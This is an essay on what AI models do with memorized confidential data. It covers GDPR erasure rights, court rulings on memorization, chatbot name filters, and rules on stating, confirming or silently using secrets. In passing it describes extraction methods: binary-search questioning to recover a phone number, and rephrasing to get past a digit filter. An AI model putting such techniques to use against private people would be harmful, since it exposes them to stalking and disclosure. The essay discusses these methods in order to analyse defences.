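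Memorization gives a developer some evidence of which kind of leak it is dealing with. A model that can recite the specification was probably trained on many copies, which suggests that the leak was widespread. This evidence isn't conclusive, because automated sites copy one another, and a hundred copies that no engineer ever opened would have the same effect on the weights as a hundred that engineers read.

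The model itself could also destroy the secret. If it gives the hardening temperatures to every engineer who asks about cracked parts, an obscure leak may gradually become general knowledge in the industry. The developer would then be right that there was nothing left to keep secret, but it would have no good answer to a demand for compensation if it had notice while the secret still existed.

### Research on hacked data

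Academic researchers have debated this too, because criminals often publish data that scholars would never be allowed to collect. Lists of stolen passwords, for example, show what people actually choose, which helps in designing better password advice. When hackers posted the crowdfunding site Patreon's database in 2015, Nathaniel Poor and Roei Davidson were already studying the site through its public pages. As they explain in *The Ethics of Using Hacked Data* (2016), they decided not to use the hacked files, which contained private material as well as the public information they had been collecting.

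Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Issues in Research Using Datasets of Illicit Origin*, reviewed more than twenty papers that used data of illicit origin and found that researchers handled the ethical issues inconsistently and sometimes ignored them. Two justifications they discuss, that the data is public and that the research causes no additional harm, resemble the first two premises of the argument about models. They don't rule such research out, but they expect researchers to identify the people it could affect, weigh the harms against the benefits, store the data securely, protect people's identities and seek review from an ethics board.

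Ienca and Vayena (2021) are more restrictive in *Ethical Requirements for Responsible Research with Hacked Data*. They want researchers to show that the data is unique, meaning that no legitimate source would do, and that the expected benefit to society outweighs the risks. Researchers should also protect the privacy of the people in the data and get an ethics committee's approval. The uniqueness condition matters because researchers could otherwise use the data's availability as an excuse to skip slower, more respectful methods.

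A developer that trains on the hacked clinic's files would struggle to meet either set of conditions. A model can learn about epilepsy from textbooks and published case reports, so it doesn't need this patient's record. The developer probably hasn't asked an ethics board about the file, or even noticed it. And the model may reveal the record itself, whereas a study of stolen passwords can report patterns across millions of accounts without printing a single password. Even people who think scholars should use hacked data freely would normally object to a paper that named the victims.

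Some benefits might justify an exception. A hacked dataset could contain the only good evidence of how a disease progresses, and refusing to use it won't restore anyone's privacy. That is an argument for extracting the medical findings under supervision, but it doesn't justify letting a public chatbot reproduce the records.

### How much each claim survives

Publication weakens the manufacturer's claim more than the claims in the other two invented cases. If competitors generally know the hardening temperatures, a model may state them like any other engineering fact. If the specification appeared briefly on one forum and the manufacturer had it removed, the model should still treat it as confidential when it has notice of the source. Many real leaks will fall between these two situations, and the developer can check whether handbooks or trade journals contain the same figures. Protecting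 a secret is worth less effort the more widely the industry already knows it.

The woman's claim depends more on what a model does with her number. While the choir's page is online, repeating the number to someone who is trying to reach the choir is a small matter. Giving it to a stranger who asks for her by name is worse, and combining it with her street and working hours is even worse. Her claim becomes stronger if the choir takes the page down, and stronger still if she asks the developer to stop, because the developer can then hardly argue that she doesn't mind.

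The patient keeps almost all of his claim to confidentiality, however many websites copy his record. He never chose to publish it, each new reader can harm him further, and strangers rarely need to know. The Epstein survivors are in much the same position if their allegations are true, since an official mistake exposed them and they have asked for the exposure to end. If the patient spoke publicly about his epilepsy, others would be free to discuss it, but not the rest of his doctor's notes. The case is harder if the hack itself makes him famous and every newspaper reports his diagnosis. A model would then protect him very little by pretending not to know the diagnosis, but it still shouldn't reproduce his file.

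## What privacy law lets a person demand

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018, lets people make demands of a developer without first showing that the developer owes them confidentiality. It covers any information that relates to an identifiable living person, whether or not it was ever secret, so it covers the choir member's phone number as well as the clinic patient's record. It doesn't help the manufacturer, because the process specification isn't about a person.

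Four of the rights in the GDPR matter most here:

- Access (Article 15): people can find out whether an organisation is processing data about them, and get a copy.
- Correction (Article 16): they can require the organisation to correct inaccurate data.
- Erasure (Article 17): they can require it to delete their data on certain grounds, for example that it processed the data unlawfully. There are exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information.
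- Objection (Article 21): if the organisation relies on its own "legitimate interests" instead of consent, they can object for reasons to do with their particular situation. It must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override theirs.

Developers that copy the web can't ask everyone for consent, so they usually rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, explains the test in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The developer must have a lawful, real and clearly stated interest and need the data to pursue it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Weighing those interests includes considering what people could reasonably expect, and a woman who gives her number to a choir is unlikely to expect a chatbot to learn it.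 Health data needs a further justification, such as the patient having clearly made it public himself. Hackers posting his file doesn't meet that condition.

These rights clearly apply to a developer's training dataset and to its chatbot's answers, but whether they apply to the model's weights is disputed. If the weights contain personal data, the developer is storing the woman's number for as long as it keeps the model, and she can ask it to erase the number from the weights. If they don't, she can make demands only about the dataset and the answers.

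### Whether weights contain personal data

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, one of Germany's regional regulators, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that a language model's weights don't contain personal data. Its main argument was that the tokens a model works with don't identify anybody. A typical model splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", but in the commissioner's view this is a fact about German, not about a woman called Mia Müller. The EU's Court of Justice has treated exam answers, IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of those points to a particular person or thing, and the commissioner concluded that weights have no such link to individuals. Denmark's regulator had taken a similar view, comparing a model to a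 statistical report.

The token argument isn't convincing, because a paper address book also consists of letters and digits that identify nobody by themselves. If a model usually produces the woman's number when someone asks for it by her name, it has learned something about her, not just about phone numbers. The commissioner also rejected a comparison with encrypted files, correctly noting that no key could restore all the training data from the weights, but the woman is asking only about her own information.

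The commissioner had a better argument about effort. Under the Court of Justice's case law, information is personal data only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate time, cost and labour. The commissioner pointed out that the $200 Nasr and colleagues spent extracting text from ChatGPT covered only the queries, not the researchers' expertise or the nine terabytes of text they needed to check the results. Such attacks might also be illegal in Germany.

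However, the woman can recognise her own phone number without nine terabytes of text, and a stranger can confirm it's hers by dialling it and hearing her answer. Some disclosures also happen without an expert attack. Weiss was an ordinary user when he got Claude to reproduce its constitution.

The EDPB adopted its opinion five months after the Hamburg paper, at the request of the Irish regulator. It said that training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, and that regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about the people in its training data is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators should consider all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost and the available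 technology.

This test is demanding because the likelihood has to be insignificant for every person in the training data. A model would fail if a stranger could easily extract the clinic patient's record, even if the model revealed nothing about almost everybody else. The EDPB also wants regulators to consider direct access to the model, so a filter on a chatbot's website may not be enough to make the weights anonymous.

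The Swiss law firm VISCHER takes a position between these two in *Language models with and without personal data*. It argues that the prompt is the means of identification, so whether a model contains personal data depends on how likely people are to use the relevant prompt in a given application. The same weights might then count as containing the woman's number in a public chatbot but not in a tool that translates repair manuals. This approach makes sense for a company that uses one model for one purpose. It is less useful once a developer has published the weights, because anyone can then put them into any application.

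The Hamburg commissioner accepts that people can still demand access, correction and erasure for what goes into and comes out of a chatbot, and that training itself must comply with the law. The Hamburg and EDPB views differ most when a company uses another company's model. The commissioner would hold only the developer responsible for unlawful training. The EDPB would expect a hospital that buys a model to check, among other things, whether the training data came from a data breach. If the clinic patient's record is in the weights, the hospital could be held responsible too.

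*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) disagrees with Hamburg and Denmark, arguing that a model that has memorized personal data may itself be personal data. The EDPB's approach fits the evidence about memorization best, since models retain some people's details and not others'. But it makes the answer hard to find, because the woman can't test how likely extraction is across all possible prompts, and the developer, which can, has an interest in finding that the likelihood is insignificant.

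### Song lyrics in the weights

A court in Munich has considered a similar question in copyright law. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. When GEMA gave ChatGPT simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of the hit "Atemlos", it reproduced the lyrics exactly or with slight changes (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). On 11 November 2025 the court ruled that the memorized lyrics counted as copies both inside the model and when the chatbot displayed them.

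OpenAI argued that ChatGPT only strings together likely words. According to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, a law firm's summary of the case, the court found it irrelevant that the model stores a work as probabilities, because people can retrieve the work from them. The court compared the lyrics with the chatbot's answers and concluded that the model had memorized them, although the court didn't know exactly what OpenAI had trained on. It also held OpenAI responsible for the answers, since GEMA's prompts were too simple to shift responsibility to the user.

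The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose how it had used them, and pay damages. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court accepted that removing training data from a model is difficult but left it to the provider to prevent further infringements.

Copyright law and privacy law use different tests, so the judgment doesn't decide whether weights contain personal data. GEMA did bring a personality rights claim, which the court dismissed, but it was about ChatGPT attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters. The ruling still counts against Hamburg's token argument, because lyrics are also made of fragments that mean little on their own. It counts less against the argument about effort, because "Atemlos" is one of the best-known German songs of recent years, and a private person's number is usually much harder to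 extract.

Other courts may disagree with the Munich ruling. A week before it, the High Court in London rejected the picture agency Getty Images' claim that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy, finding that its weights did not store Getty's pictures. OpenAI has appealed against the Munich ruling, and the appeal would probably depend on whether memorization counts as reproduction, according to *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'* (Preiss and Hersey, 2025). The appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when the same Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the music generator Suno, in a decision that is also not final (*KI-Urteil*, 2026).

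### California's answer

In September 2024, California amended its Consumer Privacy Act to specify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that are "capable of outputting personal information". So developers there can't argue that model weights hold no personal information because they are only numbers.

But the amendment gives third parties less than it seems to, because it changed the definition of personal information and did not change the rights themselves. A Californian can require a business to delete only the information that it collected from her. The developer collected the woman's number from the choir's website, so the right doesn't cover it. The number might not even count as personal information, because the Act excludes much information that is lawfully available to the public. The patient's record isn't lawfully available, so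 it does count, but the developer didn't collect it from him, and he can't demand its deletion either. The right to correct inaccurate information doesn't have this limit, so Californians may have a stronger claim when a model gives inaccurate information about them than when the information is accurate.

### One erasure request

Suppose the choir member lives in the Netherlands and a friend tells her that a chatbot gave out her number. She first needs to record what happened. The EDPB suggests that developers let people report memorized data together with the means of reproducing it, which would include the product, the date, the exact question and the answer. She should also save any links in the answer. If the chatbot found her number on the choir's page, the dispute about weights doesn't matter, because the developer can block that page and the choir can take it down.

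Next she sends the developer a request. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, lists a web portal and an email address for this, and Anthropic has a policy specifically for people who don't use its products. Anthropic may ask for enough information to confirm who she is, and if a lawyer or relative writes for her, it wants proof that she authorised them. OpenAI says it keeps a record of erasure requests to show that it has complied.

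She also has to give a legal ground. Her best option is probably to object to the processing because she is getting unwanted calls, and ask for erasure on that basis. The developer then has to show compelling grounds for continuing, which are hard to imagine for one private person's number. The patient could argue more simply that the developer never had the right to process his health data. A politician who wanted a model to forget a conviction for corruption would have much more trouble, because the exception for freedom of expression and information could apply.

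Under the GDPR, the developer has one month to reply to a request, and can take two more if it is complex.

A developer can delete a person's phone number from its training data, which protects her from future models but does not change the current one. It can stop the current model from giving out the number through further training or a filter that checks answers before users see them. This suppresses the number, which may remain in the weights, although lawyers and engineers sometimes call it removal. The developer could also train a new model without her data, but no developer is likely to do that for one phone number. Engineers have tried to make models forget data without retraining them from scratch, with mixed results.

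Anthropic reserves the right to decline a request if it has a lawful reason. If a model's output about someone is wrong, the company promises to make a reasonable effort to correct it but warns that this may not always be possible. OpenAI says it will consider requests to correct or remove inaccurate output in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

That wording accurately describes the engineering, but it shouldn't decide what the woman is entitled to. Article 17 has no general exception for data that is hard to delete. But the EDPB lets regulators consider technical and financial feasibility when they choose a remedy, along with the risks to the people concerned, the gravity of the breach and the amount of data. A regulator might therefore reasonably accept a filter for one phone number but demand much more for ten thousand hacked medical files.

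If the developer refuses or doesn't answer, she can complain to the Dutch data protection authority or go to court. According to the EDPB, a regulator that finds a developer broke the law can impose a fine or order the developer to erase part of a dataset. If erasing part isn't possible, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate. The US Federal Trade Commission went that far with smaller systems in 2021, when it required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos.

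There doesn't seem to be a published decision from 2026 in which a European regulator orders a developer to erase one person's data from a large language model's weights. People who request such erasure are therefore relying only on an opinion about what regulators could do.

### The names ChatGPT could not write

In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything else about him too.

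Users noticed such blocking in late November of that year, when ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It would start a reply, stop when it reached the name and show an error message. Users soon found that other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake. ChatGPT could write it again within days, but several of the other names remained blocked.

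OpenAI didn't explain each name, but some of these people had good reasons to complain. ChatGPT had told users that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, when he had actually reported it, and he threatened to sue. It had also accused Turley, an American law professor, of sexual harassment, citing a newspaper article that didn't exist. Scorza sat on the board of Italy's data protection authority. The same models handled the names normally when programmers used them through OpenAI's developer interface, so OpenAI had probably added a filter to ChatGPT and left the models' weights unchanged.

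A filter like this is crude, but blocking Hood's name stops ChatGPT from repeating the bribery story about him in any wording. A filter that looked for particular sentences would have missed most of the versions ChatGPT could have produced.

Blocking a name also affects other people who share it. A David Mayer who pasted in his CV for advice would have got an error message, and so would a teacher who pasted in a class list with a pupil of that name. None of them had asked for the block, and OpenAI had no practical way to consult them. One David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023, had already had years of trouble because a wanted militant used his name as an alias. The person who asked for the block may lose out as well, since Turley's readers could no longer use ChatGPT to discuss his published work. If a chatbot stops whenever a certain name appears, anyone can also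 misuse the block by putting that name on a web page to prevent the chatbot from summarising it.

These drawbacks depend on what the filter looks for. For the choir member, it could look for her ten-digit number rather than her name. That wouldn't affect her namesakes, although a determined user might get around it by asking for the digits in words. For the patient, a filter could look for his name together with a diagnosis. This would sometimes block an answer about a namesake who has spoken publicly about his own epilepsy, but it wouldn't affect most answers about people with that name. Blocking a name altogether makes sense only when the falsehoods are serious and unpredictable, and even then it should be temporary.

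### Removing a link and leaving the page

Search engines have dealt with such requests for longer. In 2010 Mario Costeja González complained to Spain's data protection authority that a Google search for his name led to two newspaper notices from 1998. The notices announced an auction of property to recover his social security debts, which he had settled long before he complained. The authority rejected his complaint against the newspaper, which had published the notices on a ministry's orders, but upheld the one against Google.

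In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice ruled that a search engine may have to remove a link from the results for someone's name even if the page is lawful and stays online. Like the American judges in *Reporters Committee*, the court was concerned about compilation, since searching for a person's name gives anyone a structured overview of that person's life. It held that the person's rights normally outweigh the search engine's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the page. The balance can change if, for example, the person has a role in public life.

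Delisting is much more precise than the filter that blocked David Mayer. Google had to remove particular links from searches for one man's name. Other people called Mario Costeja would still have found their own pages, and a historian searching for the newspaper's auction notices could still have found the one about him. The judgment also shows that a company that helps people find information can have duties that the original publisher doesn't, which answers a developer who says the woman should complain to her choir instead.

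A chatbot that searches the web can copy this remedy almost exactly by ignoring the choir's page when someone asks about the woman by name. The remedy is harder to apply to a model's weights, which contain no record of which pages a fact came from. The closest equivalent is to train the model not to give her number when asked about her, but still to answer questions about the choir. Delisting is a compromise that keeps the original available to people with a good reason to look for it, but a hacked medical file has no legitimate original to preserve. This is a reason to treat models more strictly.

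Costeja González sought delisting, but the case made his debts far better known than the notices had, and anyone who explains the judgment has to mention them.

### Changes to European law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending some of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that data under a pseudonym would no longer count as personal for an organisation that had no means of identifying the person. The Commission also wanted to let companies rely on legitimate interests to train and run AI systems, subject to conditions.

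The Commission's proposal also dealt with sensitive data that gets into a model despite efforts to keep it out. A developer that found such data would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could instead prevent the model from using the data in its answers or disclosing it. Suppression, now a makeshift, would become a recognised way to comply with the law, and the clinic patient would have a clear right to at least that protection.

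On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its own position, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It would keep the current definition of personal data, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The argument about weights would therefore continue under the same definition. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes a new article that would expressly allow developers to process personal data without consent, on the basis of legitimate interests, when developing and operating a model. Many companies already do this, but its legality has been disputed.

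The privacy group noyb has condemned the Council's text as "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026) and warned of "massive loopholes for AI". The text is not yet law. Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick, which cites Rudl's report on the member states' agreement, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Parliament, the Council and the Commission then have to agree on a text.

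If the Council's article became law, people would find it harder to argue that a developer had no legal basis for training on their data. The choir member would lose little, because her request rests on her right to object, which applies when a company relies on legitimate interests.

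## What a model may say, and when the duty yields

A developer that answers every erasure request still has to decide what its model should do when a stranger asks about the clinic patient. The model could state that he has epilepsy. It could confirm or reject the stranger's guess that he does. It could let his epilepsy influence an answer without mentioning it, for example by advising against hiring him as a driver. Or it could deny having any information about him.

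### Stating a fact and confirming a guess

Stating confidential information is the clearest breach. A model with notice that a text is restricted shouldn't recite the patient's record or the leaked hardening temperatures to a stranger, and it shouldn't give the choir member's number to someone who asks for her by name.

Confirming a guess can reveal just as much. An employer who asks whether an applicant has epilepsy, and gets a yes, has learned the diagnosis. Rejecting wrong guesses also reveals information. If a model truthfully answered yes-or-no questions about the woman's ten-digit number, a stranger could find it in 34 questions by asking each time whether it lies in the upper half of the remaining numbers. If the hardening temperature is a whole number of degrees between 500 and 1,500, ten questions are enough. A real model would probably get some answers wrong, but a patient user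 could repeat the questions. So a model should treat a guess about confidential information like a direct request for it.

That doesn't stop the model from helping people who already know. If the patient's sister mentions his epilepsy and asks what to do during a seizure, the model can take her word for it and explain. It doesn't have to confirm anything from his record.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction in the Model Spec, its public rulebook for how its models should behave. In one example from the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should make the spreadsheet because the user already has the information. But when a user supplies restricted material, the model may not fill in missing parts. By the same reasoning, a model could translate a medical record that a user pastes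 in, but it shouldn't supply a blacked-out diagnosis from memory.

### Using a secret without revealing it

Silent use is harder to judge, because the model doesn't disclose the secret and the person concerned may even benefit. Suppose a friend of the patient asks for birthday ideas, and the model leaves out a club with strobe lights because the patient has epilepsy. But if the friend then asks why the club isn't on the list, the model has to reveal the diagnosis, refuse to explain or lie.

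Other silent uses clearly wrong the patient. If a landlord asks a model to rank five applicants and it puts him last because of his record, he loses the flat and can't contest the reason, since even the landlord doesn't know it. In that respect, silent use is worse than disclosure. For the choir member, silent use differs little from disclosure, because an AI agent that rings her on a stranger's behalf without showing the stranger her number still makes the call she didn't want.

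A model may use confidential information without revealing it when the owner wants it to. OpenAI compares its model to a customer-service agent who studies a training manual and uses it to answer questions but keeps the manual itself private, which is what the company that wrote the manual wants. The manufacturer doesn't want competitors to benefit from its specification, even if they never see any of it.

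Courts have dealt with a similar problem when employees change jobs and can't leave their memories behind. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), a company that sold fresh chickens from refrigerated vans sued its former sales manager, who had set up a competing van business with several former colleagues. They knew the customers' addresses, their usual orders, the delivery routes and the prices. The English Court of Appeal held that they could use this knowledge. Employees must keep such information confidential while they work for the company. After they leave, their duty covers only trade secrets and information of comparable confidentiality, unless they have agreed to more.

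The court's factors for telling the two apart include the nature of the job and of the information, whether the employer stressed that the information was confidential, and whether the employee can easily separate it from knowledge they are free to use. The court gave secret manufacturing processes as an example of what remains protected.

In *Hooked Media v. Apple* (2020), a California appeals court took a similar view of software engineers. Apple had considered buying Hooked, a start-up that recommended apps, but hired some of its engineers instead. They did similar work at Apple and soon produced a plan that resembled Hooked's approach. The court accepted that the engineers might have drawn on knowledge and skills from their old jobs, but California deliberately lets employees do that. The evidence was not enough to show that they had used Hooked's trade secrets.

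On this approach, the exact hardening temperatures in the leaked specification are a secret, while a general understanding of why metal cracks is a skill. A model could explain how heating too fast causes cracks, even if the specification contributed slightly to its understanding, but it shouldn't recommend the manufacturer's exact settings.

The comparison is too favorable to developers, though. The law gives former employees this freedom largely so that they can earn a living, which a model doesn't need to do. Employees also learn what they know with their employer's consent, whereas the model learned from a leak. The public's interest in competition still applies to models, as does the practical difficulty Megarry saw in asking anyone to work as if they had never learned something. Those are good reasons to let a model use general knowledge, but they don't give the developer a right to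 the temperatures.

A model usually can't tell reliably which source it is drawing on, because its weights keep no record of sources. If a user asks where a temperature came from, the model produces its answer the same way it produces any other text, and it may cite a handbook that doesn't contain the figure.

Handbooks tend to give ranges, so a very exact temperature paired with an exact time is more likely to come from a company's production line. The model can also check whether it can derive the figure from published data, but this test is weaker than it looks, because a model that has already memorized the temperature can construct a derivation that ends there.

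A workable rule is for the model to give the range that a handbook would give and suggest that the user find the best setting by trial. If it can search the web and finds the exact figure in a reputable handbook, it can cite the handbook. This rule will sometimes make an answer less useful for no reason, since some exact figures aren't confidential. It will also fail to prevent some silent use, because a leaked figure can influence which range the model recommends.

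### Denying that it knows

A model that has memorized the woman's number can meet its duty of confidentiality by staying silent. It doesn't have to lie to a stranger by denying that it has memorized the number, though the lie would protect her for the moment. The American Bar Association's Model Rules prohibit even lawyers, whose duty of confidentiality is unusually strict, from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person.

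The best argument for lying is that some people have no right to the truth. If a woman's violent former partner asks whether the model knows her new number, many people would think a lie justified if nothing else could protect her. But the model can decline to answer. A policy of denying that it has such information would also mislead people who have a right to know. If the woman herself asks whether the model has her number and it says no, she has no reason to ask the developer to erase it.

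*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason. Because Claude talks to so many people, a lie that seems right in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. The document says Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, even with a white lie such as praising a disappointing gift, but it allows Claude to withhold information.

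A model can also deny something falsely without lying. It has no way to search its weights, and a number it fails to recall in answer to one question might still come out in answer to another. A model that says "I don't have her number" is therefore claiming more than it knows, even if it has never produced the number. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a rule in the latest Model Spec under which a model may not claim to have stored, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows that it has. The rule is about what a model remembers of its users, but it would make just as much sense for what a model learned in training.

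### Neither confirming nor denying

The honest alternative is to say something like "I don't give out private people's phone numbers, whether or not I know them." American lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in the 1970s to try to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist asked for records of the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the news, the CIA refused to confirm or deny that any existed.

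This answer protects a secret only if the model also gives it when there is nothing to hide. Suppose an employer asks a model whether each of 100 applicants has epilepsy, and the model has memorized medical records that show it for two of them. If it says "I have no information" about 98 people and "I can't discuss that" about the other two, its refusals have identified both patients. Even if it also refuses for ten of the 98, a refusal raises the chance that an applicant has epilepsy from 2% to about 17%, or two in twelve. In general,

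P(record | refusal) = pr / (pr + (1 − p)q)

where p is the share of applicants with such a record, r is how often the model refuses when there is a record, and q is how often it refuses when there isn't. The employer learns nothing from a refusal only when r and q are equal. The question itself therefore has to trigger the refusal, and what the model remembers must make no difference.

That is difficult to guarantee, because the model generates its refusal with the same weights that hold the record. It might phrase the refusal differently for the two patients, or refuse slightly more often when the employer repeats the question. A fixed sentence that software inserts whenever a user asks about a private person's health would reveal less, but it would interrupt the sister who only wants first-aid advice.

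Non-committal answers also do harm when a rumour is false. If a user asks whether Brian Hood went to prison for bribery, the model should say that he didn't, and that he reported the bribery. Refusing to confirm or deny would leave the user suspicious of an innocent man. For public allegations, the model can rely on the public record. Non-committal answers are better suited to private details that a stranger has no good reason to ask about.

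### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to decline requests for a person's private or sensitive details, even when those details are already on the web. This is a root-level rule, so neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can switch it off. What counts as private depends partly on context, and models should still provide information about public figures that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm.

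OpenAI explains the rule through examples. If a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address, the model should give the office's details. If the user then asks for the mayor's personal mobile number, the model should decline and offer to help through official channels. If a user asks for estate agents in Plano, Texas, the model should give names and contact details, because the agents want customers to call them. The same reasoning covers a plumber who advertises a number, but not a choir member whose number appears on a membership list.

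In another example, a user who wants to propose a business partnership asks for the email addresses, home addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and credit card details of everyone at a company called Acme. The model should withhold the private details, including any that have leaked online, and suggest a better way to approach the company. OpenAI considers it a mistake for the model to refuse flatly, or to collect employees' names from professional networking sites, generate likely email addresses and send test messages to find out which ones work. So the rule covers guessing private information as well as repeating it.

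The rule would protect the choir member and the patient from a stranger who asks for their details. Whether it covers silent use is less clear, because OpenAI words it as a limit on answering requests. Under a separate rule, the model must refuse, without confirming or denying, when someone tries to obtain privileged information. But the examples of privileged information are OpenAI's internal policies, the model's hidden reasoning, and messages and files from current users and developers. They don't include facts about outsiders that the model absorbed in training.

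On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a revised Spec, which the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes as a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. However, the new explanation of what root-level rules are for emphasises preventing the exposure of private personal information more, and preventing physical harm less, which Mowshowitz thinks was a change for the worse.

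The revised Spec also explicitly calls for contextual integrity. In KIberblick's account, if a user has told the model about her pregnancy and later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues, the draft must not reveal the pregnancy. More generally, the model should not use or mention something merely because it is available, which is the closest OpenAI comes to a rule on silent use. The section covers past conversations, saved memories, files and results from searches or other tools. It would be natural to extend it to training data, and the model would then have to leave the patient's epilepsy out of the landlord's ranking.

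The models sometimes break these rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. OpenAI's tests of the Spec as a whole put GPT-5.4 Thinking's compliance at 87%.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. In the January 2026 constitution, Askell and colleagues distinguish the people whose instructions Claude should follow from those whose interests it should consider, and they put third parties in the second group. They want Claude to weigh privacy among other values, but they don't list types of information that it must withhold. They say that when Claude declines, it should be open about not helping, though it needn't give its reasons, and it shouldn't pass off a deliberately poor answer as its best effort. By that standard, Claude could give a non-committal answer about the woman's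 number but shouldn't pretend not to understand the question.

Neither the October 2025 Spec nor the January constitution has a specific rule for trade secrets or leaked company documents, and KIberblick reports none among the latest changes to the Spec. Both companies tell their models to respect intellectual property, which people often take to include trade secrets, but OpenAI's examples are song lyrics and a paywalled newspaper article. A model can refuse to print a song's lyrics and still discuss what the song is about, whereas a summary of the process specification that includes the temperatures reveals everything of value. The manufacturer would be better protected by a rule about restricted technical information that also covered what the model should do when the industry already knows the information.

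### Consent and requests about oneself

Most duties of confidentiality have exceptions, and whether one applies depends on the facts. A model in an ordinary chat can rarely check who is asking and can't be sure that what it remembers is true. These two weaknesses matter more for some exceptions than for others.

Consent is the simplest exception. If the patient wants a new doctor to see his diagnosis, the doctor may see it. But anyone can type "he said I could ask", so a model that accepted this claim would not protect the patient. Consent works better when the business running the service checks it. A hospital can make its doctors log in, record which patients have agreed, and give the model access only to those patients' files. Askell and colleagues already let what the business says about its users affect Claude's answers. If the business states that its users are intensive-care teams,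 Claude should be more willing to answer medical questions it might otherwise treat with caution.

Even there, the model should take the diagnosis from the hospital's file, not from its weights. The file is more likely to be right, and the patient agreed to let the doctor see it, not to let a developer train on a stolen copy. His consent also doesn't cover what the record reveals about his brother.

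Someone who asks a model for the choir member's number is probably not the choir member, because she already knows it. She seems to have an even better claim to an answer, since she can't breach her own privacy by learning her own number, but her question would look the same as anyone else's. When the journalist Novak asked five chatbots for his own number, nothing in the question distinguished him from somebody stalking him.

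Her real concern may be whether the model gives out her number. The model can't answer that reliably, and if it confirmed a number she typed in, it would do the same for an impostor checking a guess. It should tell her how to make an access or erasure request, because the developer's staff can verify her identity and test the model properly. Similarly, if the patient wants his medical record, the model should refer him to the clinic, which has the original.

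People with a good claim to confidential information, unlike many with a bad one, usually have a better source for it than a model's memory. This is a strong reason for a model not to make exceptions based on an unverified story. It doesn't apply to every case, since a person may have lost their papers or fallen out with their clinic, but even then a chatbot's possibly inaccurate recollection would be a poor substitute.

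### Danger to life

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at its hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that when therapists determine, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, they must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean breaking the patient's confidence to give a warning.

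Rule 1.6(b) of the Model Rules permits lawyers to reveal a client's information to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm, but it doesn't require them to. They may reveal only what they reasonably believe is necessary. The official commentary gives the example of a client who has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply.

Preventing a death matters more than keeping a diagnosis or a manufacturing process secret, so a model's duty of confidentiality should yield when a life is at risk. But the model will seldom need to reveal what it has memorized. Suppose a user writes that a man has collapsed and is shaking, gives his name, and asks whether he has epilepsy. Without using his medical record, the model can and should tell the user to call an ambulance, keep the man from hitting his head, time the seizure, and turn him on his side when the shaking stops.

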